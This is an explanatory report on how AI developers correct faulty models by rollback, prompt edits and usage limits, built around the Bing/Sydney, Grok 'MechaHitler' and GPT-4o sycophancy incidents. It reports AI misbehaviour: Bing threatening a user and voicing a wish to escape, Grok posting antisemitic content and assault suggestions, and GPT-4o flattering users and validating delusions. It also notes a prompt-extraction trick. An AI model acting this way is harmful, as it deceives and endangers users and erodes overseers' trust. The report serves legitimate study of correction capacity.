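# Rolling back AI models: versioned releases compared with continual updating

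## Versions, updates and the steps of a correction

Rolling back an AI model means returning a live system to an earlier stored state after a newer one turns out badly. Programmers have long done the same with ordinary software, keeping old releases so that they can reinstall them. The practice carries over to AI because most developers train a model, stop changing it, test it, and release it as a fixed version that stays in use until the next one replaces it. Some companies and research groups are now working on systems that keep learning while people use them, and such systems have no natural stopping points to go back to. Rollback appeals to a developer whose model has begun to flatter users or write insecure code because it removes the fault without anyone having to work out how it arose inside the model, which is often beyond present methods.

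### The parts of a deployed system

An AI model is only one component of what people talk to, though they use the word "model" for the whole thing. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish the AI model, which computes outputs from inputs, from the AI system, which also includes the interface and the configuration that connects the components. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in and produce mostly text. A model's output for a given input depends largely on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. A version is a fixed set of weights that a developer has released under a name or a date.

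The operator can change the other parts without any training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, such as to keep answers short, that the operator gives the model before the user's message. *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists code that surrounds the model: the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that look for harmful requests or replies) and the sampling logic, which uses the probabilities the model computes to pick each next piece of text. Memory is information that the system stores outside its weights and reads in later sessions, such as a user's name or a project's naming rules. The operator can also change the limits on how long a conversation may run, how many requests a customer may send and who has access.

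An operator can restore last week's system prompt, reinstall earlier code, delete a memory entry or tighten a limit without touching the model's weights. Correcting the weights is harder and less precise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts a harmful document, which an operator can delete from the store that a model reads, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody yet knows how to remove reliably. A developer can load an earlier checkpoint if somebody kept one, but this also discards whatever the newer weights did better.

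A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "systems gain" for improvements that come from tools, prompts and surrounding code. Their example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a security hole unknown to the software's makers. They argue that a model's performance depends on finding the best arrangement of these parts, which the developer may not do before release. A new tool or a reworded prompt may also bring out faulty behaviour that nobody saw when testing the weights without it.

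### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Most language models reach the public through a cycle of four stages. Developers first train the model, starting with a long pre-training phase in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training in two steps. The company first adjusts the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, and the training procedure scores them using a set of reward signals and shifts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's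 final behaviour.

The second stage is the freeze. The developer stops changing the weights, and everything after that concerns one unchanging object.

In the third stage the developer evaluates that object. An evaluation is a test with set questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the results. As of May 2025, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat performance, had experienced staff talk to the candidate model at length, and ran safety evaluations that could block a launch. It used checks for hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) and deception mostly to track progress over time, so a poor result on them would not by itself stop a release.

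Deployment, the last stage, often begins with a small group of users. In an A/B test, the developer gives different versions to different groups and compares the results; OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a teaching chapter for practitioners, describes two other cautious methods. In a shadow evaluation, the new model processes the same requests as the old one, but users see only the old one's replies. A canary release sends the new model's replies to a limited group. A shadow evaluation is safer, but developers cannot learn from it what happens when people act on the new model's replies.

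A versioned model stays fixed between updates. This freeze is easy to overlook, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, and the value of testing depends on it. When a government institute tests a model and reports on it, the report is useful because the public is using the same model that the institute tested. The findings apply until the next update, when the institute can test again.

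Pacchiardi and colleagues formalize this by writing the probability of each possible response as p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which consists of its weights, its memories, the earlier turns of a conversation and whatever else it carries forward. In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value z₀, so the probability of any response depends only on x, for every user and on every day. Wording can still vary because the system samples each response at random from those probabilities. But if a tester samples enough responses in January, the results will still hold in July, at least for the kinds of input tested.

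Real products meet this condition only in part. Chat systems use the earlier turns of a conversation, and many now keep memories between conversations, so z changes even though the weights do not. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID (the exact name by which a programmer calls a model) and releases any new version under a new ID. But it warns that changes to the router, the classifiers or the sampling can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged ID. For some older Claude models, a short alias points to the most recent dated snapshot, so a customer who uses the alias instead of the full dated name may get a different model from one month to the next.

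### How often systems change

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, each with new post-training and evaluation. That is fairly fast for the usual schedule. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* says most language model providers other than Cursor release a new named model every few months.

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, including a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Within two hours, the company can release a new checkpoint of Tab and gather enough user reactions for another round of training. It moves this quickly because its learning method estimates how to improve a model from samples of that model's own behaviour. Once training changes the weights, the old samples no longer represent the model's behaviour, so the company has to release the new checkpoint to gather more.

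Cursor runs a similar loop for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how each round starts with billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. The company turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs the result through its evaluations and deploys it if it finds no significant regression. A round takes about five hours. At that pace, Cursor could produce about 140 checkpoints in a month, compared with OpenAI's five major updates in a year, but each round still includes all four stages. Each checkpoint is a fixed version that has been tested and could be stored, though the testing has to fit into hours.

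Some systems go further and change their weights during use, with no separate release. This remains mostly a research matter. Goemans and colleagues explain that training on new tasks tends to damage a model's existing skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so current language models stay largely static. Experiments are moving quickly, though. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (Rio Times, 2026) covers a study by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, with ordinary training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate and the experimenters could always return to the original model. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent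 replication.

Researchers disagree about whether a growing memory belongs on this scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes in the weights, because an operator can delete a stored note. Pacchiardi and colleagues count three levels: learning within a single conversation, learning through an external store that persists between sessions, and learning through changes to the system's own parameters. Their wider definition is better for studying how users notice faults, because a user gets worse answers whether the cause is in the weights or in a memory file. The Oxford distinction is better for studying reversal. Continual updating here covers changes to both weights and stored memory that happen during use and in response to it. Drift is the difference that develops over time between a system's current behavior and its behavior when tested.

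Current AI products often update different parts on different schedules. A chat assistant may have weights last changed months ago, a system prompt edited this week and a memory updated today. Cursor's products use weights that change often but still go through tests. Other firms sell updating as a service. According to Inc. Russia, a start-up called Trajectory automatically retrains its customers' models on feedback from their work. Calling a product "versioned" or "continual" is therefore not very informative without saying how often each part changes and whether anyone checks the changes before they reach users.

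### The five steps of a correction

Correcting a faulty system requires having a known reference state to compare it with, noticing the fault, diagnosing its cause, deciding to act, and reversing the fault. Correction capacity is the practical ability to do all of this. A failure at any one step can leave the fault in place.

In an invented example, a firm that sells a coding assistant replaces version 7 with version 8 in March and rewrites the system prompt on the same day. Version 8 has a fault. It tends to write code that catches errors and discards them, so the program keeps running as if nothing had gone wrong.

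The firm's known reference state is version 7. Nobody thought to count discarded errors when testing it, so the test report doesn't include a count. But the firm kept version 7's weights and system prompt, so it can still run that version and count the discarded errors now.

The same update can count as a loss or a gain, depending on the reference score. AI Engineer gives an example with made-up scores, in which a model scores 50% on a skill before training, 80% just after training on it, 85% after a second round of training on something else, and 70% after a third. The final score is 15 points below the model's best, 10 below its score just after it learned the skill, and 20 above its starting score.

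The same trouble turns up in real measurements. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested updates to driving planners, programs that decide where a car should go next. Over 12 training runs of one planner, performance in simulated driving fell during the learning and stayed down, yet the standard measure of forgetting showed no change. That measure uses the score just after each round of learning as its baseline, so the baseline already includes any loss that occurred during the learning. The benchmark instead compares each update with the planner already in service, which is the natural comparison for a firm considering rollback because that is the planner it would go back to.

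The firm is slow to notice the problem. Programs crash less often and customers accept more of the assistant's suggestions, so the usual measurements look good. In the third week, a customer complains that a nightly job has been losing orders without any error message, and an engineer investigates.

She then has to find the cause, which could be the weights or the system prompt. She gives the same 200 programming tasks to each combination of the two and counts how many answers discard an error.

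| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Version 8 | 41 | 43 |

The count depends mainly on the weights, so restoring the old prompt would achieve almost nothing. If the count had changed with the prompt instead, editing the prompt would have been enough. Fixed versions make this kind of comparison easy because the engineer can change one part while keeping the other the same. They also narrow the search for a cause. For example, Anthropic tells customers that unexpected behaviour under a stable model ID most likely comes from an infrastructure update. A thorough engineer would also run both versions on older and recent requests, as AI Engineer recommends, in case the customers' work has changed as well as the model.

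A manager decides whether to act, and she has reasons to hesitate. Version 8 is faster, solves more tasks and has pleased most customers. She could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to report errors, put a filter in the surrounding code, or wait for version 9. She decides that silent failures in other people's programs are worse than a slower product.

To reverse the update itself, the firm then only has to send all requests to version 7 again. But the code that customers accepted during those three weeks stays in their programs, and somebody has to find it. Version 7 will also read any notes the assistant saved to memory in that time, such as "this project prefers quiet error handling". AI Engineer makes the general point that restoring an older model changes what the system does next but undoes none of its completed effects.

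The stored copy of version 7 helped people compare the versions, diagnose the fault and reverse the update. But they noticed the fault only because a customer complained, and the decision to reverse it depended on a manager willing to give up a better-selling product. Many accounts of how AI might go badly wrong, including one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describe a gradual failure in which people can correct such faults for a while and then no longer can. How much of that ability depends on having versions?

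## Bing in 2023 and Grok in 2025: faults corrected around the model

In February 2023 Microsoft responded to hostile replies from its Bing chatbot by limiting the length of conversations. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded to antisemitic posts from its chatbot Grok by switching it off and deleting some of its instructions. By their own accounts, the companies changed limits, instructions and code, and neither reinstalled an earlier model. This made the repairs quick, but unless the companies did more than they described, it left in place whatever the model's weights had contributed to the problem.

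### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chat feature that ran on a language model from OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) called this a limited preview, which people joined through a waitlist. The company wanted their feedback to improve its models as it expanded the preview to millions of users.

After a week the preview had reached more than 169 countries, and most testers seem to have been content. Microsoft reported that 71% of them gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. A few had alarming conversations. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts the best-known one, with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. The chatbot's replies gave its name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape from the search engine, declared love for Roose, and claimed that he was unhappily married. *Microsoft limits Bing conversations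 to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* (Engadget, 2023) quoted an exchange from Reddit in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and accused the user who corrected it of being rude. Another user had tweeted about a trick for extracting the chatbot's hidden instructions. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from those weeks, the chatbot threatened to expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job.

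Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that it believed there were two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both explanations fit how chatbots work. The model computes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the fifteenth question, that conversation makes up much of the input, so a strange tone in one reply can make a strange tone in the next more likely.

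On Friday 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that after the fifth turn the product would prompt the user to start a new topic, and the user would clear the context, the text that the model had been reading. Clearing the context returns a conversation to its starting state, so the cap worked as a very small rollback that Microsoft imposed on everyone after five questions.

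Microsoft justified the limit with usage data. It said the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That figure probably understates how many conversations were at risk, because Microsoft had said the trouble started at about 15 turns, and 50 messages make 25 turns even if questions and replies were counted separately. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft reported in *The New Bing and Edge* that users had more than 45 million chats in the first month, at roughly three per session, which makes about 15 million sessions. If 1% of those sessions ran to 50 messages, there were about 150,000 long conversations that month.

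In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, from the following week, Microsoft acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions, and said that finding unusual uses was the reason for a preview with outside testers. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' terms, the weights had stayed fixed while the rest of the system's internal state moved further from its starting value with every turn, and Microsoft had done most of its testing near that value.

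By then users were asking for longer chats. Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, and said it would soon allow 100 a day. On 8 March, Digital Trends (2023) reported limits of 10 turns a session and 120 a day. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported that they were 30 and 300 by 1 June.

Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so something besides the limit had probably changed by June. It may have been the weights, the system prompt, the filters or the company's tolerance for odd replies. In February Microsoft mentioned continuing "improvements in the model", and in March Mehdi cited steady progress with the quality of the experience. Neither remark shows whether the company retrained anything, which is still not public. The episode is good evidence that a cap can contain a fault almost at once,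 but it doesn't show that Microsoft removed the fault or how it might have done so.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft was warned before the launch. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on the company's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, which had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resemble those Roose and others received.

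Microsoft confirmed to reporters that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The company said lessons from those tests had informed the new preview, but it did not comment when Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange. The trials also ran in Indonesia, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*.

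Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of the lab, but an ordinary user had apparently discovered something very similar in a field trial eleven weeks before the launch. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the thread as a sign that Microsoft had known in November how the chatbot could behave and had launched it anyway.

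The thread shows only that a complaint reached Microsoft's website. Ben Schmidt, the information designer who drew attention to the thread in February, remarked that the Microsoft representative who answered had no idea what was going on, so perhaps nobody who understood the product read the complaint. The Indian trial also used earlier models, so even a careful reader in November could not have been sure that the new model would behave the same way. The obvious way to find out would have been to test it in long, quarrelsome conversations. The forum has since gone offline, and only an archived copy of the thread remains, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) notes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*.

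Microsoft handled the later steps of this correction well and the earlier ones badly. It had a tone in mind for the chatbot but, by its own admission, had few long test conversations to use as a reference. Users and journalists noticed the fault, which took about a week counting from the launch, or twelve weeks counting from Gupta's complaint to the cap. Microsoft diagnosed it in days because the bad conversations had an obvious feature in common, but the diagnosis was rough, and the company published no test of it. The decision to cap conversations was easy because five turns suited most users and Microsoft could relax the limit gradually. Applying the cap required no training, so a tester who had somehow reached a sixteenth question the next day would presumably have seen the same behavior.

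### Grok's restored prompt in May 2025

When a user of X, the social network xAI owns, types "@grok" in a post, Grok replies publicly from its own account. Anyone can read those replies, copy them and compare them with older ones, so people notice its faults sooner than they would in a private chat, but any harm the faults do also happens in front of a larger audience.

In May 2025 Grok began to answer unrelated posts, including one about a picture of a dog, with paragraphs on an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. When X users pointed this out to Grok, it apologized and then returned to the subject. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern on 14 May. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized change made to the system prompt early that morning, and that it restored the previous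 prompt without rolling back the model's weights.

xAI made three promises at the time. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code together with the history of every change. It would stop single employees from altering the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. It attributed that prompt change to a former OpenAI employee.

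After xAI removed the instructions behind the February case, The Decoder found that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before. In tests in April, the bot no longer repeated its old criticism of the two men, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some adjustment to how the system picks its words. The evidence doesn't show which it was, but someone reading only the prompt would have missed either change.

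### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", without describing how. Over the weekend the company added lines to the published system prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that these lines told the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. By Sunday there were reports of strange replies. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes one in which a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood, and the bot answered with an old conspiracy theory about Jewish executives.

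xAI's own explanation (2025) starts a day later, with an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. According to xAI, the update unexpectedly reactivated eleven deprecated instructions, which programmers had stopped using but not deleted, and the system began adding them to the bot's other instructions. Several were harmless, such as those to reply in the language of the post and to admit when an answer was a guess. Others told the bot not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to distrust mainstream authority and media, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

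On 8 July the bot praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video game character, mocked a Jewish-sounding surname, and gave one user detailed suggestions for breaking into another user's house and assaulting him. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to a senators' letter in *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (2025), from John Hickenlooper's office. xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 PM Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update went live.

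To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault goes away. It identified three lines in old code as responsible: the one about offending the politically correct, the one about reflecting the tone of a post, and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led the bot to prioritize engaging the user over its other instructions and to repeat whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. Microsoft had described similar behavior in Bing, whose model at times reflected the tone of the person writing to it, though with no reported instruction to do so.

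The company then deleted the added instructions. It tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and it announced closer monitoring and new checks before release. By then it had decided to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub. Grok returned to X within days (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

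Here the reference state was good, and outsiders could see some of it. eWeek could compare the July posts with one from June in which Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic. People outside the company, at least, also noticed the problem quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), a reporter at Fortune, had reported on the changed prompt and users' complaints by 10:53 AM Eastern time on 8 July, more than seven hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI stated that it observed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately. Even if "morning" meant noon, the company took over three hours to switch the bot off, and it attributed the timing to increased abusive use.

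The slow step was therefore deciding to disable the bot. xAI didn't need a finished diagnosis to do that, and it had promised in May to monitor Grok around the clock. In their July letter, the senators asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place. Once engineers had found the lines, removing them was easy. Removing the posts took longer, and on 11 July, three days after the shutdown, members of the House of Representatives complained that countless offensive posts were still on X.

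### Whether the model was at fault

In August Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered the House members. According to Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and denied that it had involved any change to the model's weights, training data or fine-tuning. She wrote that other services using the same model had behaved normally throughout.

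The argument has some force, because when the same weights behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another, as in the invented coding firm's test, the instructions made the difference. But instructions can only bring out text that the weights make reasonably likely. To learn how much the weights contributed, xAI would have had to give the same eleven instructions to a different model and count the antisemitic replies. Its statement reported no such test and gave no figures for the ablations xAI did run.

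On 12 July, the day xAI's apology appeared, Musk wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not been enough because there was "too much garbage coming in" from the foundation model, the large trained model on which a company builds its products. Maginative (2025) reproduces the post, in which he added that the next foundation model, V7, should be much better. Musk was complaining about political bias in both directions, so the remark isn't a technical finding about the events of 8 July, but it suggests that deleting some old instructions had not fixed everything.

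People outside the company also linked the posts to the model's training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by them, because developers first train such models on unfiltered online text. In a letter that Josh Gottheimer's office published as *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), House members asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the training data and the weights, given how readily the bot produced them once some filters were gone.

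The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* questions whether the fault was a "bug", discussing xAI's explanation under the heading "A flimsy excuse". The article traces the posts to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. Its strongest evidence is that the repaired prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were empirically supported. If xAI wanted a bot that offends some people, the fault was that Grok went too far, which is hard to test for.

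xAI's account also doesn't fully fit the dates. The reply about Hollywood appeared before the code change of 7 July, so the reactivated instructions cannot explain it. The weekend's prompt might, and so might whatever Musk was referring to on 4 July. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt on 8 July, the same day that it disabled the bot. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, from that evening, which credited X's users with helping it to "identify and update the model". A month later, Lim held that nobody had changed the model. The two statements may be compatible, since the first could describe how xAI works in general. But there were several changes in four days and xAI explained only the last, so an outsider can't tell how much each was to blame.

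Both sides are probably partly right. The old instructions probably turned scattered bad replies into a surge, and the content of those replies probably came from the weights. Deleting the instructions was sensible in either case, because it was the fastest way to stop the surge.

### What the public prompt history was good for

GitHub keeps every published change as a separate entry, called a commit, with the old and new text side by side. Outsiders used this record of Grok's system prompt as something close to a versioned release. Reporters could quote the weekend's new lines while the bot was still running, see xAI withdraw one of them on 8 July, and check what the company put in its place.

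The history was incomplete, however. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched it for the sentence that xAI had blamed most prominently, about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, and didn't find it. That is consistent with xAI's story, in which upstream code added the text to what the model received. But it means that the published prompt did not contain all the instructions the bot was following, so nobody reading it on the morning of 8 July could have found the lines xAI later blamed. Willison called the company's practice of updating the repository by hand "clearly not adequate" and proposed that every newly deployed prompt should appear there automatically. Even that would cover only the instructions, and the softened answers from the spring had shown that Grok's behaviour could change while the prompt, according to xAI, stayed the same.

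A week after the shutdown, xAI made a more successful disclosure in the same repository. It had announced a new model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts, and users found that it sometimes gave its surname as "Hitler". Willison (2025) explains that the model has no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet, where it could find a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said about the subject. xAI changed the prompts, instructing the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to reach its own view instead of relying on stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison linked to the commits, so anyone could read the exact wording and see that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to one of the new lines.

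The surname problem shows how little the July deletion could undo. xAI had removed the instructions, but the bot's posts had already spread across the web, and they came back as search results for a newer model. AI Engineer's point about completed effects applies here to text that anyone can copy. The repair also had the usual limit of a fix by instruction, which is that each new line blocks one route to the bad behaviour, and somebody has to discover the next route before anyone can block it.

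Such instructions are also easily undone. The July fault itself began when a code change altered which instructions the model received. A cap on conversation length is hard to keep too, because customers will press for longer sessions, as Bing's did within days. If a tendency lies in the weights, an operator who uses only limits and instructions has to keep them in place for as long as the model is in service and check them again after every change to the surrounding code. Musk's plan for xAI was to wait for a better foundation model. A developer who can't wait has to deploy different weights, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it went back to an earlier GPT-4o.

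## GPT-4o in April 2025: restoring an earlier model

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. About five days after starting to release the update, OpenAI had restored the previous version. This is the clearest public case of a developer removing a fault in a model's weights by restoring older weights. OpenAI also documented it unusually well, in a long post-mortem published on 2 May that covered the training, the checks before release and the repair.

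### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and told users little about it. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* lists better judgement about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. But by Saturday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he had conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively, and promised a fix.

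*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The chatbot replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) collected worse examples, including one in which the model described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised that person's clarity and self-trust.

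OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that Altman that day blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the model's annoying personality. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the older model back overnight, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would have it later that day.

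### Why the prompt came before the weights

An operator can replace a system prompt in one step, and the change takes effect with the next message. OpenAI used a new prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared the slower repair. Willison (2025) published the old and new wording, which a user had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

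At first OpenAI seemed to blame the old wording. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked there, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had "found an antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Suspecting the phrase was reasonable, since xAI would blame a similar instruction for Grok's posts in July. OpenAI said the patch still mitigated much of the harm, but it published no measurements.

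Some people doubted that the patch would be enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that a prompt cannot simply switch off sycophancy once training has put it in a model's weights. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told users on Reddit that system prompts are too blunt for teaching a model subtle skills such as how to disagree gracefully.

OpenAI has said only that the rollback took 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so it presumably ran many copies of the model on many machines. Each copy would have to load the older weights before it could answer anyone, and switching them all at once would risk an outage. A gradual switch also lets engineers stop if the older model works badly with code that has changed since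 it was last in service.

Besides rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in production, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on its next major model. Users therefore got the older weights with newer instructions.

### How the update passed its checks

Only one of OpenAI's pre-release checks, in which experienced staff talked with the model, showed any sign of the fault.

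The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a suitable test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

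The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered people trying to use the model to cause harm, but also some high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Neither category is a good fit for a user who enjoys being told that a bad idea is brilliant.

The A/B test favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users, who preferred the one that staff came to call HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the product team had made how often users returned an important measure of success. So the fault probably raised the return rate that OpenAI was using to choose between versions, just as customers of the invented coding assistant accepted more suggestions because it hid its errors.

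Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, guessed that people tend to prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side but tire of flattery when every answer contains it, Fortune reported. She compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then drew a public backlash. OpenAI's first statement partly supports her guess, since the company said it had focused on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But Jang said that some people had liked the outgoing personality, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether most users disliked HH.

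Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources said that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version, HH, too eager to validate the user and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting. The reporters' account makes it look more like OpenAI accepted a risk than failed to see it.

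OpenAI's test results were good, but some of its testers were uneasy about the model's manner. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who compared the post-mortem to a good report on a service outage, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. Their unease deserved more weight than a hunch about, say, mathematics, because the company's other tests measured mathematics well and manner badly. In the company's defence, a developer that held back every update on a hunch would release very little, and hunches about tone are often matters of taste.

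### The cause in training

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together encouraged sycophancy. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

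### What the earlier version made possible

Users had been talking to the previous version since late March, so OpenAI had about four weeks of evidence about how it behaved. When complaints multiplied within days of the next release, the company had an obvious reason to suspect that release. The history of the system prompt also made another explanation unlikely, because the suspected phrase had been there long before the complaints.

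The engineers could also act before they understood the cause. The rollback was already under way when staff met on the Monday to work out what had gone wrong, and OpenAI was still trying to fully understand the fault when it wrote its post-mortem. Comparing the two versions could show that the update was responsible, but not which of its changes was. Finding that out takes further experiments, such as retraining the model without one of the changes, and a rollback gives a company time to run them without exposing users to the fault.

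The version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same problem. Staff called it GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was one of the updates Altman meant when he complained about "the last couple". OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Signs of the problem had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a rush of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The problem therefore began before 24 April, though it became much worse then.

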